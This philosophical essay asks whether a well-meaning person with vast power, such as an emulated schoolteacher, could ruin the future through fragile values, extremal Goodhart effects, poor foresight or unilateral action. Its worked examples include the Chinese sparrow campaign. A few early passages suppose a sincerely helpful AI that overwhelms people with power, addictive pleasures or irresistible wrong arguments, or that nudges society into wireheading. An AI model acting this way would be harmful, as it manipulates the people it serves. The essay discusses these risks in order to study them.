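In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI safety, argued that human values might not work in situations no human has faced. Dai saw no reason to think that these values lack two well-known weaknesses of machine-learning systems, which learn from examples. Such systems often fail under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those they were trained in, as when a car trained to drive in the Arizona sun encounters snow. They also fail on adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has searched for because the system gets them wrong. For example, researchers changed a photograph of a panda in ways too slight for a person to see, and a program then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence.

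An AI that sincerely wanted to help people could still expose these weaknesses. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, and applying their values would then produce more or less random answers. It might offer pleasures that affect them the way video games and social media do, but far more strongly. If someone asked it for moral advice, it might come up with a wrong argument that was almost impossible to resist.

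Even finding out what someone wants carries this risk. Suppose the teacher's AI uses an accurate model of her to predict how much she would like each of a billion possible futures, then shows her the one with the highest score. If even one in a million of those futures appeals to her only because of some quirk in her brain, there are a thousand of them, and the one she is shown may well be among them. Choosing from a list of ten would have been safer, because such a short list is unlikely to include any of them.

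Other people might also deliberately look for her weak points. Dai thinks attacking is easier than defending, because an attacker can easily check whether the victim now believes what the attacker wanted, while it is hard to say in general how manipulation differs from useful information. She could refuse all outside messages, but then she couldn't learn from anyone else.

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, were among those who replied. Christiano agreed that some situations make people behave badly, and that thinking well about values is much harder than manipulating them. He doubted that the comparison with machine learning added anything, since the details of the problem and the possible remedies are so different. An engineer can retrain an image classifier on a million of its own mistakes, for example, and nobody can do that to a judge. (Somebody could do it to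 an emulated judge, which is not obviously good news.)

Dai answered that the comparison changes how much people should trust themselves. Dai had previously thought of human values as working software with a few rare bugs, but now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a "small, hard to define region" surrounded by a great deal of bad behaviour. People could fix rare bugs as they appear, but if Dai's picture is right, the teacher should expect her reaction to any truly new case to be unreliable until she has reason to think otherwise.

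Shah partly agreed. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" in unfamiliar environments, but wasn't sure explicit reasoning would fail too. People can notice that a case is strange, slow down and think. Their reasoning has already worked in environments quite unlike those it evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to ones they have seen.

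Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can go wrong in the same direction, as happens when someone badly wants to believe something, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Confusion also doesn't tell people what to do. Dai cited Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases where humans had already defeated this safeguard, and doubted that it would hold against anything smarter.

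Shah's reply seems strongest for beliefs about the physical world. Engineers reasoned their way to the Moon, where none of their ancestors had been, but they also tested every rocket and watched some explode. If the teacher reasons her way to a ten-thousand-year sentence, no comparable test can show her that she is wrong. She can only compare the result with her other judgements and other people's, and the brain-death case suggests that this works tolerably when there are plenty of other people and enough time.

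### Can someone's values be wrong about themselves?

A deeper objection came from a reader who asked what it could mean for values to misfire. When a program calls a panda a gibbon, people can see that it is mistaken. But if the teacher prefers one strange future to another, there is no further fact about her values that the preference could get wrong. The reader also expected someone comparing two completely alien situations to be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random. If she later came to prefer one, it would probably be because she had learned something about it, not because her values had changed.

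Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. If a cosmic ray struck the teacher's brain and gave her a craving for triangles, few people would call that one of her real values. A ranking that her brain produced by accident in a situation it was never suited to looks more like the craving than like her love of her children. Careful philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the less arbitrary values to new cases.

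Dai also conceded that people's values apply to their mental picture of a situation, so they can't judge a situation that is too alien to picture. But the mental processes that form these pictures can also go wrong. Dai's example was that many ineffective charities may survive because they appeal to whatever part of the brain estimates how much good we are doing, and that part is easy to fool.

Indifference in a ruler would be little comfort anyway, because she still has to decide. If she must sentence a thief and has no preference among the punishments, his sentence will depend on which one her clerk mentions first.

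People sometimes recognise that their values misfired only after the situation has ended. Another reader overlooked this delay in arguing that people either can never identify such situations, which makes the problem hopeless, or can identify them, which makes them immune. Many people who had no doubts while they belonged to a cult have been horrified, after leaving, by what they did in it. They recognised the mistake only after somebody had got them out or the money had run out. A person with unlimited money and nobody above her might never reach that point.

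### Two goods and a hundred hours

A gap in someone's values does more damage the more freely she can act on them. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it. The relevant version here is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that match on ordinary options diverge when someone pushes one of them to an extreme.

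Suppose the teacher cares only about lessons. She has 100 hours to divide between lessons, *a*, and play, *b*, and the actual benefit to her pupils is √(*a* × *b*). The benefit is greatest, at 50, when she splits the hours evenly, and zero when she spends them all on one or the other.

Suppose a teacher divides 100 hours between lessons and play and always chooses as many hours of lessons as she can, but the value to her pupils is the square root of the product of the two. In an ordinary school, the timetable, the parents and the head keep lessons between 45 and 55 hours, so she chooses 55 hours of lessons and 45 of play. That is worth √2,475, or 49.7, which is about half of one per cent below the best split, and no inspector would notice the loss. If she then gains the power to set any timetable, she chooses 100 hours of lessons and no play, which is worth 0. Splitting the hours at random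 would have been worth about 39 on average.

She could have believed that only lessons matter without being foolish. If she grew up in a village where children never had more than 50 hours of lessons, each extra hour made them better off, and her experience always confirmed her values.

Now suppose she does care about play, but too little. She maximises *a*<sup>0.9</sup> × *b*<sup>0.1</sup>, which gives play a weight of 0.1 when it should have 0.5. With unlimited power, she chooses 90 hours of lessons and 10 of play, worth √900, or 30. That is a serious loss, but the children still have something like a childhood. If she gave play a weight of 0.4, the result would be worth 49.0, close to the maximum of 50.

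Whether wrong weights are safe depends on how she thinks the two goods combine. Suppose she gets the weights almost exactly right but adds the goods together, maximising 0.51*a* + 0.49*b*. An hour of lessons then always seems to her slightly better than an hour of play, however little play is left, so she again chooses 100 and 0.

| What she maximises | Worth when lessons must be 45 to 55 hours | Worth with no limits |
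|---|---|---|
| √(*a* × *b*), the true worth | 50 | 50 |
| *a*<sup>0.6</sup> × *b*<sup>0.4</sup> | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| *a*<sup>0.9</sup> × *b*<sup>0.1</sup> | 49.7 | 30 |
| 0.51*a* + 0.49*b* | 49.7 | 0 |
| *a* alone | 49.7 | 0 |

The four mistaken versions of the teacher run identical schools until somebody removes the limits. We therefore can't tell which kind of mistake a person is making by watching how she behaves within ordinary limits, which is how we learn most of what we know about anyone's decency.

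For power to be safe, "slightly wrong values" would have to mean values that are only slightly wrong about every option, including the wildest. Suppose the teacher's score for each option is always within 1 point of its true worth. She can overrate her favourite by at most 1 point and underrate the best option by at most 1, so she loses at most 2 points however powerful she becomes. The teacher who adds the goods together is within 0.4 points of the truth on every timetable the school allows, but 51 points out on the timetable she eventually chooses.

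### Missing a nose

Yudkowsky believes that human values contain several components that can't be left out without losing everything of value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it is making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is left to enjoy them. He concludes that "a single blow and all value shatters", but adds that only some blows would do this.

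Yudkowsky hopes the future will contain strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. He argues that even this hope is a human value, and that a mind without it would have no reason to fulfil it.

The best-known objection, from Grace (2022) in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is that all of these examples set some component of human value to zero, which tells us little about what happens if it is slightly too high or too low. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but a program that has learned from many photographs almost never does. Grace thinks people might similarly leave out boredom when they try to write human values down, but a system that learned those values from many examples would be unlikely to.

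This objection applies better to the teacher than to most AIs, because nobody wrote her values down. If her emulation is accurate, she has boredom, sympathy and curiosity in roughly the usual human proportions, along with components of human values that no philosopher has listed.

She could still lose one of them in either of two ways. She could edit it out, and boredom is the one she would be most tempted to remove, since she faces centuries of subjective time and would suffer less without it. Or she could leave it out of an order. If she commands obedient AI, she has to put her wishes into words, and her instructions for a billion people's schools or hospitals may omit something that she would have supplied without thinking in her own classroom. She would be drawing the face from memory after all. (An AI that understood her well might ask about the nose.)

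Grace also reports not knowing how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. It might be a slightly different idea of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy. The teacher who adds when she should multiply may be an example. Suppose a ruler values comfort and freedom in nearly the right proportions, but believes that enough comfort can make up for any loss of freedom. She would be a good mayor, but if she could provide unlimited comfort, she might leave people no freedom and feel that she had treated them generously.

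### Everybody else as a paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what happens if people apply the fragility argument to one another. Writers on AI risk often imagine a machine that wants only paperclips and turns the whole universe into them, and they use "paperclipper" for any agent whose ideal future would be worthless to us. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), he traces how their assumptions could make most humans paperclippers too:

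1. Some agent will become capable enough to control the future, and will push it as far as possible towards its own values.
2. If an agent pushes values that far, even a slight error in them leaves almost nothing worth having.
3. People's values differ at least slightly, and would still differ after everyone had thought them through.
4. So, by the standards of any one person, almost anybody else with that much capability would ruin the future.
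5. Each person's values also change slightly over time, so her own later self would ruin it too.

Carlsmith doesn't defend the first premise here, since it is a common assumption among the writers he is discussing. He bases the second on extremal Goodhart. Two sets of values may match well over the options people usually choose from, but an agent with vast power searches a far larger range, where the match may fail completely. The future it likes best would then be no better, by the other set of values, than one picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because somebody still has to explain when and why the match fails.

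He supports the third premise with examples from his friends. Some of them would be content to repeat a perfect experience forever, or to live in a machine that gave them wonderful illusions, two of the futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and think in much the same way, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even the classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which kind of bliss to produce.

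Ordinary selfishness causes similar trouble. Bob wants good things for Bob and his family, and Sally wants them for hers.

Thinking harder may not bring people's values together the way it tends to bring beliefs together in science. The usual explanation, which Carlsmith takes from Yudkowsky, is that "reality hits back" when a prediction is false, but nothing similar happens when an aim is mistaken. A person trying to reconcile her conflicting values has little to guide her beyond consistency and the values she happened to start with. Even consistency can be hard to reach. Grace describes somebody who prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. She notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, but her preferences are still circular.

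The last step makes the argument look absurd, as Carlsmith intends. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might change a person's values a little. If any small change is enough to ruin the future, she can protect it only by taking over the universe immediately, and even that would be too late, because her values would have shifted slightly while she was thinking. One reader went further and distrusted even the present self, since power might corrupt it at once.

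He doesn't accept the conclusion. He expects that a great many people would do far better than paperclips, and presents the argument to show where a certain way of thinking leads. Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting or weakening at least one premise, and he thinks all of them are open to question.

### Ways out

Values might not be fragile in the way the second premise needs, though the worked example supports this only for some errors. If a ruler weights lessons and play 60 to 40, someone who weights them equally would still value the resulting future at 98% of the best one, so it would be wrong to equate the ruler with a paperclipper.

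Grace reaches a similar view with a different argument. If people would still have somewhat different values after any amount of thought, then "human values" refers to a region, not a point. A single person might also end up in different parts of that region depending on the order in which she considered things. Being governed by an agent with values anywhere in the region is then no worse in expectation than being governed by another human, or by a version of yourself who had read the books in a different order. This is reassuring about slightly inaccurate AI, but it is reassuring about the teacher only if being governed by a random human with unlimited power would be acceptable, which is the question at issue.

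The first premise may be false too, because people seldom push anything as far as they can. For example, someone who can already have anything money buys should be much less greedy. Carlsmith mentions that selfish wants in general might be satisfied, leaving the rest of a person's resources for her more generous values. He calls this a convenient assumption that somebody would have to test, and the wish to be admired may never be satisfied.

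People also care about what other people want, and this is perhaps the most promising way out of the problem. One reader of the essay pointed out that if part of what I want is for you to get what you want, my ideal future can't be worthless to you. The reader argued that values linked in this way don't diverge at the extremes. The teacher doesn't have to know that play matters if she cares somewhat about whatever her pupils care about, because their wishes will cover what she misses.

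How much concern is enough again depends on how she combines it with everything else. If she maximises *a*<sup>0.9</sup> × *b*<sup>0.1</sup>, where *b* is now whatever her pupils want, a weight of one tenth saves most of the value. If she instead adds the two together with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, her pupils get nothing even though her concern is sincere, because an hour spent on lessons always adds more to the total. It would be safer for her to guarantee them a fixed share that she never trades away.

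Carlsmith names two more ways the problem might be avoided. People's values might converge after enough reflection, which is the main hope in the case for long reflection, or nobody might get that much power in the first place. He thinks much of the problem comes from imagining any agent at all as dictator of the universe, and that people with different values have lived together so far partly because they could restrain one another. Whether divided power would keep working is a question for the comparison between one trusted person and the alternatives.

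### Eight billion people with other aims

A commenter on the essay thought the argument was probably flawed because it implies that ordinary population growth is bad for you. If it is bad for you when powerful agents with different values come into existence, then every birth must be bad for you too, because each baby will grow up to want something slightly different and will reduce your share of control. But a world of 8 billion people seems better to live in than one of 800 million, even for someone entirely selfish, because more people make more discoveries and more things to buy, and this outweighs the smaller share of control.

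Another reader replied that babies don't become dictators of the universe. In the everyday world, most of what Alice does leaves Bob no worse off, and nearly everyone agrees on things like keeping oxygen in the atmosphere. Carlsmith asked what would happen if Alice had all the power and Bob had none, and we can't learn anything about that from population growth.

The reply seems right, but the comparison still shows that the argument depends on whether people need each other. The baker despises his customers' religion but sells them bread because he wants their money. The teacher with unlimited power, like the villager with a private army and a granary that never emptied, needs nothing from anybody, so all the differences that trade made harmless would begin to matter at the same time.

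A third reader described a world in which everyone wants plenty of food for themselves and nobody minds if others starve. By the definition above, they are all paperclippers to one another, but they would still all vote for a machine that fed everybody. Sometimes people only need their values to be included, and it doesn't matter much that nobody else shares them. The difficulty is building the machine before one of them has the power to build a different one.

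Another comment questioned whether moral theories guide people's behaviour at all. People may mostly use them to justify what their instincts and circumstances already incline them to do. When a new technology arrives, some call it the devil's work, but a generation later almost everyone uses it and has adjusted their principles to fit. People who disagree fiercely about whether to endanger one person to save ten might also act much alike if they ran a hospital and faced that choice every week. If so, a utilitarian and a Christian would act more alike in power than their books suggest. Their principles would also do little to restrain them, so the outcome would depend on how well their shared instincts suited the new situation.

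### A bowl with thin sides

Slightly wrong values would matter less if they tended to correct themselves. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai takes this idea from Christiano's work on AI that accepts correction. Such an AI might start with only a rough idea of what its user wants, but it would know that the user wants it to have a better one, and would try to improve. Any AI that starts with a close enough idea therefore ends up with the right one, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to the same end point a basin of attraction.

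Dai says that the user may be wrong about her own values, if that is possible, and that an AI which follows her perfectly will follow her mistakes too. Such an AI is safe only if people with distorted values tend to move towards what they would truly want.

Dai sorts the distortions into three kinds. A person can give too much weight to the religion or ideology of her day. She can have bad habits that affect how her values develop, such as ignoring arguments against her beliefs, admiring people for their certainty, or choosing advisers who agree with her, as many powerful people do. Or she can be careless with dangerous new things, such as exotic experiences, changes to her own mind, or messages that an AI has designed to persuade her.

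Bad habits of this second kind seem the most dangerous of the three, because they affect how quickly a person corrects all her other errors. If someone starts with 500 moral errors, and each year adds one and corrects 5% of the total, the number falls towards 20 and stays there, because she is then correcting as many as she adds. A second person starts with only 20 and also adds one a year, but she has surrounded herself with flatterers and corrects just 0.1% a year. After 1,000 years she has about 640, so it would have been a mistake to choose her because she had fewer errors at the start.

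Someone replying to Dai guessed that the bowl is very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. A person who starts with good general principles for finding mistakes can have many wrong opinions and still remove them faster than she adds new ones. Those principles may also be easier to get right than particular moral questions, because she can see which of them are useful in practice. But she won't notice if the principles themselves are badly wrong.

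There may also be more than one bowl. Another reader described a society in which people and a helpful AI influence each other over many generations. Every step looks reasonable to the people alive at the time, much as each pill did to Gandhi, and the society could settle permanently into any of several states. In one of them, everyone might have an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre and not object to it.

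The reader wanted a way to tell whether we would be right to object to such people or whether they might understand more than we do. The proposed test was whether they could still survive as hunter-gatherers. People made content by electrodes would sit still until a predator killed them, so their contentment shouldn't count for much. The test is sensible for creatures with bodies, but the schoolteacher would fail it as soon as she became an emulation, because she would no longer have a body.

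## How a well-meaning person could cause a catastrophe by accident

Suppose the schoolteacher stays kind through a thousand years of power, and her values lead her to sensible judgements in even the strangest cases. She could still cause a catastrophe by being wrong about what her actions will do. People make this kind of mistake every day, and others mostly survive it because the person who makes it has too little power to do much harm.

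### A friend who can stop time

Rohin Shah, who took part in the debate with Dai, disagreed with G Gordon Worley III, a writer on AI alignment, about how much this weakness protects us. Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) argues that making AI serve human values requires research into what those values are, because people are confused about them. Shah replied that his friends are confused about human values too, yet they are more or less on his side, and that AI systems like his friends but superintelligent sounded broadly fine to him.

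Worley thought friends seem safe only because they can't push very hard for what they want. Shah then asked him whether the world would be better or worse if a friend became ten times as intelligent, or could stop time for everything except herself and a laptop that still had internet access.

Worley argued that a well-meaning friend who became much smarter would make things worse. Most people's small successes and failures mostly cancel out, leaving a slight gain or loss. A much smarter friend would be more effective, so unless she was exactly right about how to do good, she could easily do the harm that in most people is "buffered by their ineffectiveness". A man who believes that herbal tea cures cancer might persuade two neighbours to drink it, and they will probably still see their doctors, but as health minister he could close the cancer wards.

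But greater effectiveness would multiply the successes too. Suppose someone makes ten decisions, of which six do one unit of good each and four do one unit of harm each, for a net gain of two. If she becomes ten times as effective and no wiser, the net gain becomes 20. Worley's conclusion therefore depends on a further assumption. Perhaps a larger share of decisions go wrong at a larger scale, as the previous section's argument about extremal Goodhart suggests. Or perhaps great harms are worse than great benefits are good, which seems right when the harm is permanent. A village whose harvest fails can get food from its neighbours, but not if every harvest fails at once.

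As evidence, Worley said that well-intentioned dictators often make things worse because power amplifies their misunderstandings. Shah asked for examples, and said he expected to object that the dictators either weren't well-intentioned or couldn't really impose their decisions and had to use most of their power to keep it. Worley gave three examples: Joseph Stalin's collectivisation of farms, the shogun Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan in the 1630s, and Hugo Chávez's nationalisation of Venezuelan industries.

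None of the three is clearly a case of a well-meaning person causing a catastrophe by accident. Stalin took grain from starving peasants and deported those who resisted, so it is hard to believe he meant well. Closing Japan helped the shogun suppress Christianity and keep rival lords from growing rich on foreign trade, and two centuries of peace followed, so it isn't clear that the policy did net harm. Chávez survived a coup and a long strike at the state oil company, and had political reasons for wanting control of industry.

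Rather than press these objections, Shah asked why nobody had undone the decisions. That is perhaps the better question, since a mistake does much less damage if somebody soon reverses it. Worley replied that people did eventually undo the first two. Until then, he said, either the rulers and their successors still believed that the good outweighed the harm, or the truth was too hard to discover.

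Shah also asked whether Worley would make his friends ten times less intelligent, if making a friend ten times as intelligent would be bad. Shah argued that it would be a surprising coincidence if people already had exactly the best level of intelligence. Shah guessed that Worley cared about friends being equally intelligent, and asked how much everyone's intelligence should then be raised or lowered together.

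Worley denied that the present level of intelligence is ideal but accepted much of the rest. Leaving aside outside threats such as asteroids, he thought people would be safer from themselves if they were less intelligent. Chimpanzees may not have very happy lives, but they won't go extinct because one of them wanted a lot of bananas, whereas people built atomic weapons despite their intelligence.

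Setting aside outside threats is a large concession, though, because chimpanzees are endangered, largely by humans, and aren't intelligent enough to prevent it. Shah's question about raising everyone's intelligence together also bears on the teacher's case. If only she became ten times as intelligent, other people would have to take her reasoning on trust, whereas they could still spot her mistakes if everyone became that intelligent.

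### Reach and foresight

The disagreement depends on a person's reach, meaning how much her actions change and for how long, and on her foresight, meaning how well she can predict those changes. Accidents get worse whenever reach grows faster than foresight. If her reach grows tenfold and her chance of a serious mistake falls to a tenth, the expected harm from each decision stays the same, but if her chance of a mistake only halves, the expected harm is five times as great.

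The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that modern technology had already changed what ethics requires of people. He explained that older moral codes didn't blame people for the distant effects of well-meant and well-considered acts, because people had too little power to need to see far ahead. A medieval farmer who dug a bad ditch might flood his neighbour's land. People who can alter the climate have a duty to know what they are doing, but Jonas believed that their ability to predict would always lag behind their ability to act. He concluded that recognising one's own ignorance had become a duty too.

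Worley admitted that dictators are an imperfect comparison, because someone ten times as intelligent would also be better at thinking through consequences. He doubted that better foresight would fully offset that person's greater reach, and cited the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals. That thesis doesn't support his doubt much, because it is about a mind's goals rather than its ability to predict consequences.

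A better reason for doubt is that some things are very hard to predict at any level of intelligence. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. If they double every two days, instruments ten times as accurate extend the forecast by less than a week. The power to act can grow faster, since ten times as many bulldozers move ten times as much earth. Other mistakes appear only at a large scale. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java with a fault that went unnoticed for nine years and affected only very long lists.

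Shah's two versions of the friend also differ in foresight. A more intelligent friend might see consequences that everyone else has missed. The friend who stops time can read and think for as long as she likes, but she can't learn from the world while it is stopped. The teacher has nearly the same problem, because a four-month trial of a new crop would take more than 300 years of her life. She would need extraordinary patience to wait for the result before planting the crop everywhere.

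It is unclear whether greater capability would make her more cautious. She would have good reason to be, since someone who already has everything she wants gains little from a successful gamble and could lose a great deal. But the experiments described earlier suggest that power makes people bolder and more attentive to rewards than to dangers. A clever person can also make a better argument for going ahead.

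### A thousand decisions

Shah accepted that a well-intentioned superintelligent AI could make mistakes. He thought it "pretty unlikely" that they would be existential catastrophes, ones that destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, and he expected such an AI to do more good than harm overall. He didn't argue for this in the exchange. How reassuring it is depends on how many times the AI, or the teacher, would have to rely on luck to avoid a catastrophe.

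In the earlier example of the teacher's yearly decisions, a 0.1% risk of irreversible disaster per decision grows to 63% over 1,000 decisions. Keeping that total near 1% requires a risk of only 0.001% per decision, and even then the total reaches 63% after 100,000 decisions.

These figures assume that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that, as far as we know, the teacher's judgement is equally likely to be perfect or to carry a 0.2% risk each time. The average risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of disaster in 1,000 decisions falls to 43%. The chance is lower because all the disasters fall in the case where her judgement is imperfect.

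She can stay safe forever only if her risk keeps falling towards zero. If her first decision has a risk *p*₁ of causing a disaster, her second a risk *p*₂, and so on, her chance of never causing one is (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …. As long as no single risk is 100%, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … is finite. Even a risk that shrinks towards zero gives an infinite sum if it shrinks too slowly. Every row in the table below starts with a risk of 0.1%.

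| Risk in later decisions | Chance of disaster within 1,000 decisions | Within 1,000,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% divided by the square root of the decision's number | 6% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.1% lower each time than the time before | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| 1% lower each time | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% lower each time | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The second row looks much safer than the third for the first thousand decisions, but in the long run it is worse.

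*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same condition to a whole civilisation, with risk accumulating over time instead of over decisions. One of its examples shows how growing reach can outweigh improving foresight. The danger in year *t* is proportional to the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², which represents safety measures improving on a fixed schedule. Suppose the danger starts at 1% a year. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the risks add up to 2% over all time, so the civilisation has a 98% chance of surviving. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>1.5</sup>, the sum is infinite and disaster is certain, even though the safety measures improve exactly as before. The teacher could easily end up in the second case, because she would invent at 1,000 times human speed but see the effects on crops, climates and human bodies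 only at the ordinary rate.

Growing wealth might reduce the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reason that as people get richer, they value further consumption less and their own survival more, so they are willing to spend more on safety. In their main illustration, the annual danger is proportional to *A*<sup>α</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>, where *A* is the most a society could consume, *x* is the fraction it does consume, and β is larger than both α and 1. If α is 1, β is 1.5, and the society gives up all further growth in consumption for safety, the danger is proportional to 1/√*A*. If *A* grows by 2% a year, the danger then falls by about 1% a year. If the annual danger starts at 0.1%, the society has roughly a 90% chance of surviving for ever.

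This only works if extra spending reduces the risk by that much. Some new technologies may carry a risk that doesn't shrink however slowly people approach them, so the only way to avoid it is to leave them alone. But refusing all new technology isn't safe either. In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if a risky technology already exists, halting progress means living with that risk indefinitely.

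The teacher could also make fewer irreversible decisions. Ten decisions that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe carry a total risk of about 1%, so cutting the number from 1,000 to ten reduces the risk as much as making every decision 100 times safer. She could try new policies in one district, keep seeds and records of whatever she replaces, and learn from near misses. But she would need foresight to know which decisions are irreversible. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

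There is also a limit to how small a risk she can be sure of. Her calculation gives the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound, and it may not be. Ord and colleagues write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the soundness of the argument, so that

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in 1,000 isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend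 on them.

If one in 1,000 of the teacher's arguments is flawed, and one flaw in 100 leads to disaster, flaws alone use up the entire 0.001% risk of disaster she is allowed per decision. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would help a lot, because the two would rarely both be wrong. An argument from a copy of her with the same blind spots would help much less.

### Many well-meaning people, or one

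When several well-meaning people can each act without the others' consent, another kind of accident becomes possible. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

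In their model, a project has a true value that nobody knows. Each person estimates it with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If a harmful project's true value is one standard error below zero, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With *N* people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>. The table also shows an equally beneficial project, whose true value is one standard error above zero.

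| Who can act | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 people | 97% | almost 100% |
| Any one of five people | 58% | almost 100% |
| One person only | 16% | 84% |

Giving the decision to one person therefore lifts the curse. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that only the tallest member of the group may act, and find that it works surprisingly well. Its weakness is that nothing corrects the tallest person's own mistakes, and the same is true of a sole ruler. She also blocks 16% of the beneficial projects, nearly all of which somebody would have carried out if everyone had been free to act. (Requiring several people to agree is another remedy, which comes up in the comparison between one trusted person and the alternatives.)

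A very long life could bring the curse back, because she has to approve an irreversible project only once for it to go ahead. Suppose the teacher reconsiders the same harmful project every 50 years, and her errors are independent each time because her mood, her reading and her theories have all changed. Over 1,000 years, she has a 97% chance of going ahead, the same as the chance that at least one of 20 separate people would. If she makes the same error every time, her chance stays at 16%. A fixed prejudice is therefore safer here than an open mind, but only if the prejudice is against the project.

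As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who know others have the same opportunity should act only when a project looks clearly good, not just slightly better than nothing. On their assumptions, two people should each require an estimate of the project's value at least 0.54 standard errors above zero, and four people should each require one at least a full standard error above zero. The teacher could apply this rule to herself by counting her future selves among the other people.

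Bostrom and colleagues also concede that the historical record may favour people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, however, that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Unlike a maverick who rules everyone else, Ellsberg also had plenty of people above him who could object, prosecute him or publish a reply.

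### China's war on sparrows

China's campaign against sparrows is a better example for Worley than any of his three dictators. In 1955 Mao Zedong, who led the ruling Communist Party, was helping to draft a plan for agriculture when farmers complained that sparrows ate their grain. He added sparrows to a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. In 1958, as part of a drive for rapid economic growth called the Great Leap Forward, millions of people destroyed nests, broke eggs, shot at birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep sparrows in the air until they died of exhaustion.

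Officials claimed that about two billion sparrows were killed. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), an interview with the economist Shaoda Wang, notes that researchers distrust the figure because officials had political reasons to inflate it. But sparrows nearly disappeared from the country. They had been eating insects as well as grain, and in 1959 insects spread through the countryside and stripped the leaves from city trees. From 1959 to 1961, between 16.5 and 45 million people died in what was probably the worst famine in history.

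In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and three colleagues (2025) estimated how much of this was due to the loss of the sparrows. They had no sparrow counts from before the campaign, so they used modern sightings, climate and soil to work out how well each county suited the birds. They took harvest figures from local histories that committees compiled decades later, when nobody had a target to meet. Then they compared harvests before and after 1958 between counties that suited sparrows well and those that suited them badly.

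Before the campaign, harvests in counties well suited to sparrows had not been falling behind those elsewhere. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less damage, did better in those counties. This suggests that bad weather wasn't the cause, although some of the gain in sweet potatoes came after 1960, when the government let farmers grow them for themselves.

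Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the country's lost crops and about 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5% of the famine's total, to the killing of the sparrows. The crop estimate is firmer than the death estimate. When they use the full suitability score and average over 1958 to 1961, they cannot distinguish the rise in the death rate from zero. The rise is clear in 1960, the worst year, and in a simpler comparison of counties above and below the median suitability, where the counties more suitable for sparrows had about five more deaths per 1,000 people a year. The national total also assumes that the effect grows in proportion to a county's suitability.

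#### Ignorance, false reports and motive

Ignorance only partly explains Mao's decision to exterminate China's sparrows. The biologist Zhu Xi had warned that sparrows control pests. He cited the Prussian king Frederick the Great, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to bring birds in from abroad. Nobody knew whether sparrows in China saved more grain than they ate, and Zhu asked for more research before anyone decided, but Mao went ahead. Since the insects multiplied within about a year, a trial in a few counties would probably have given him the answer.

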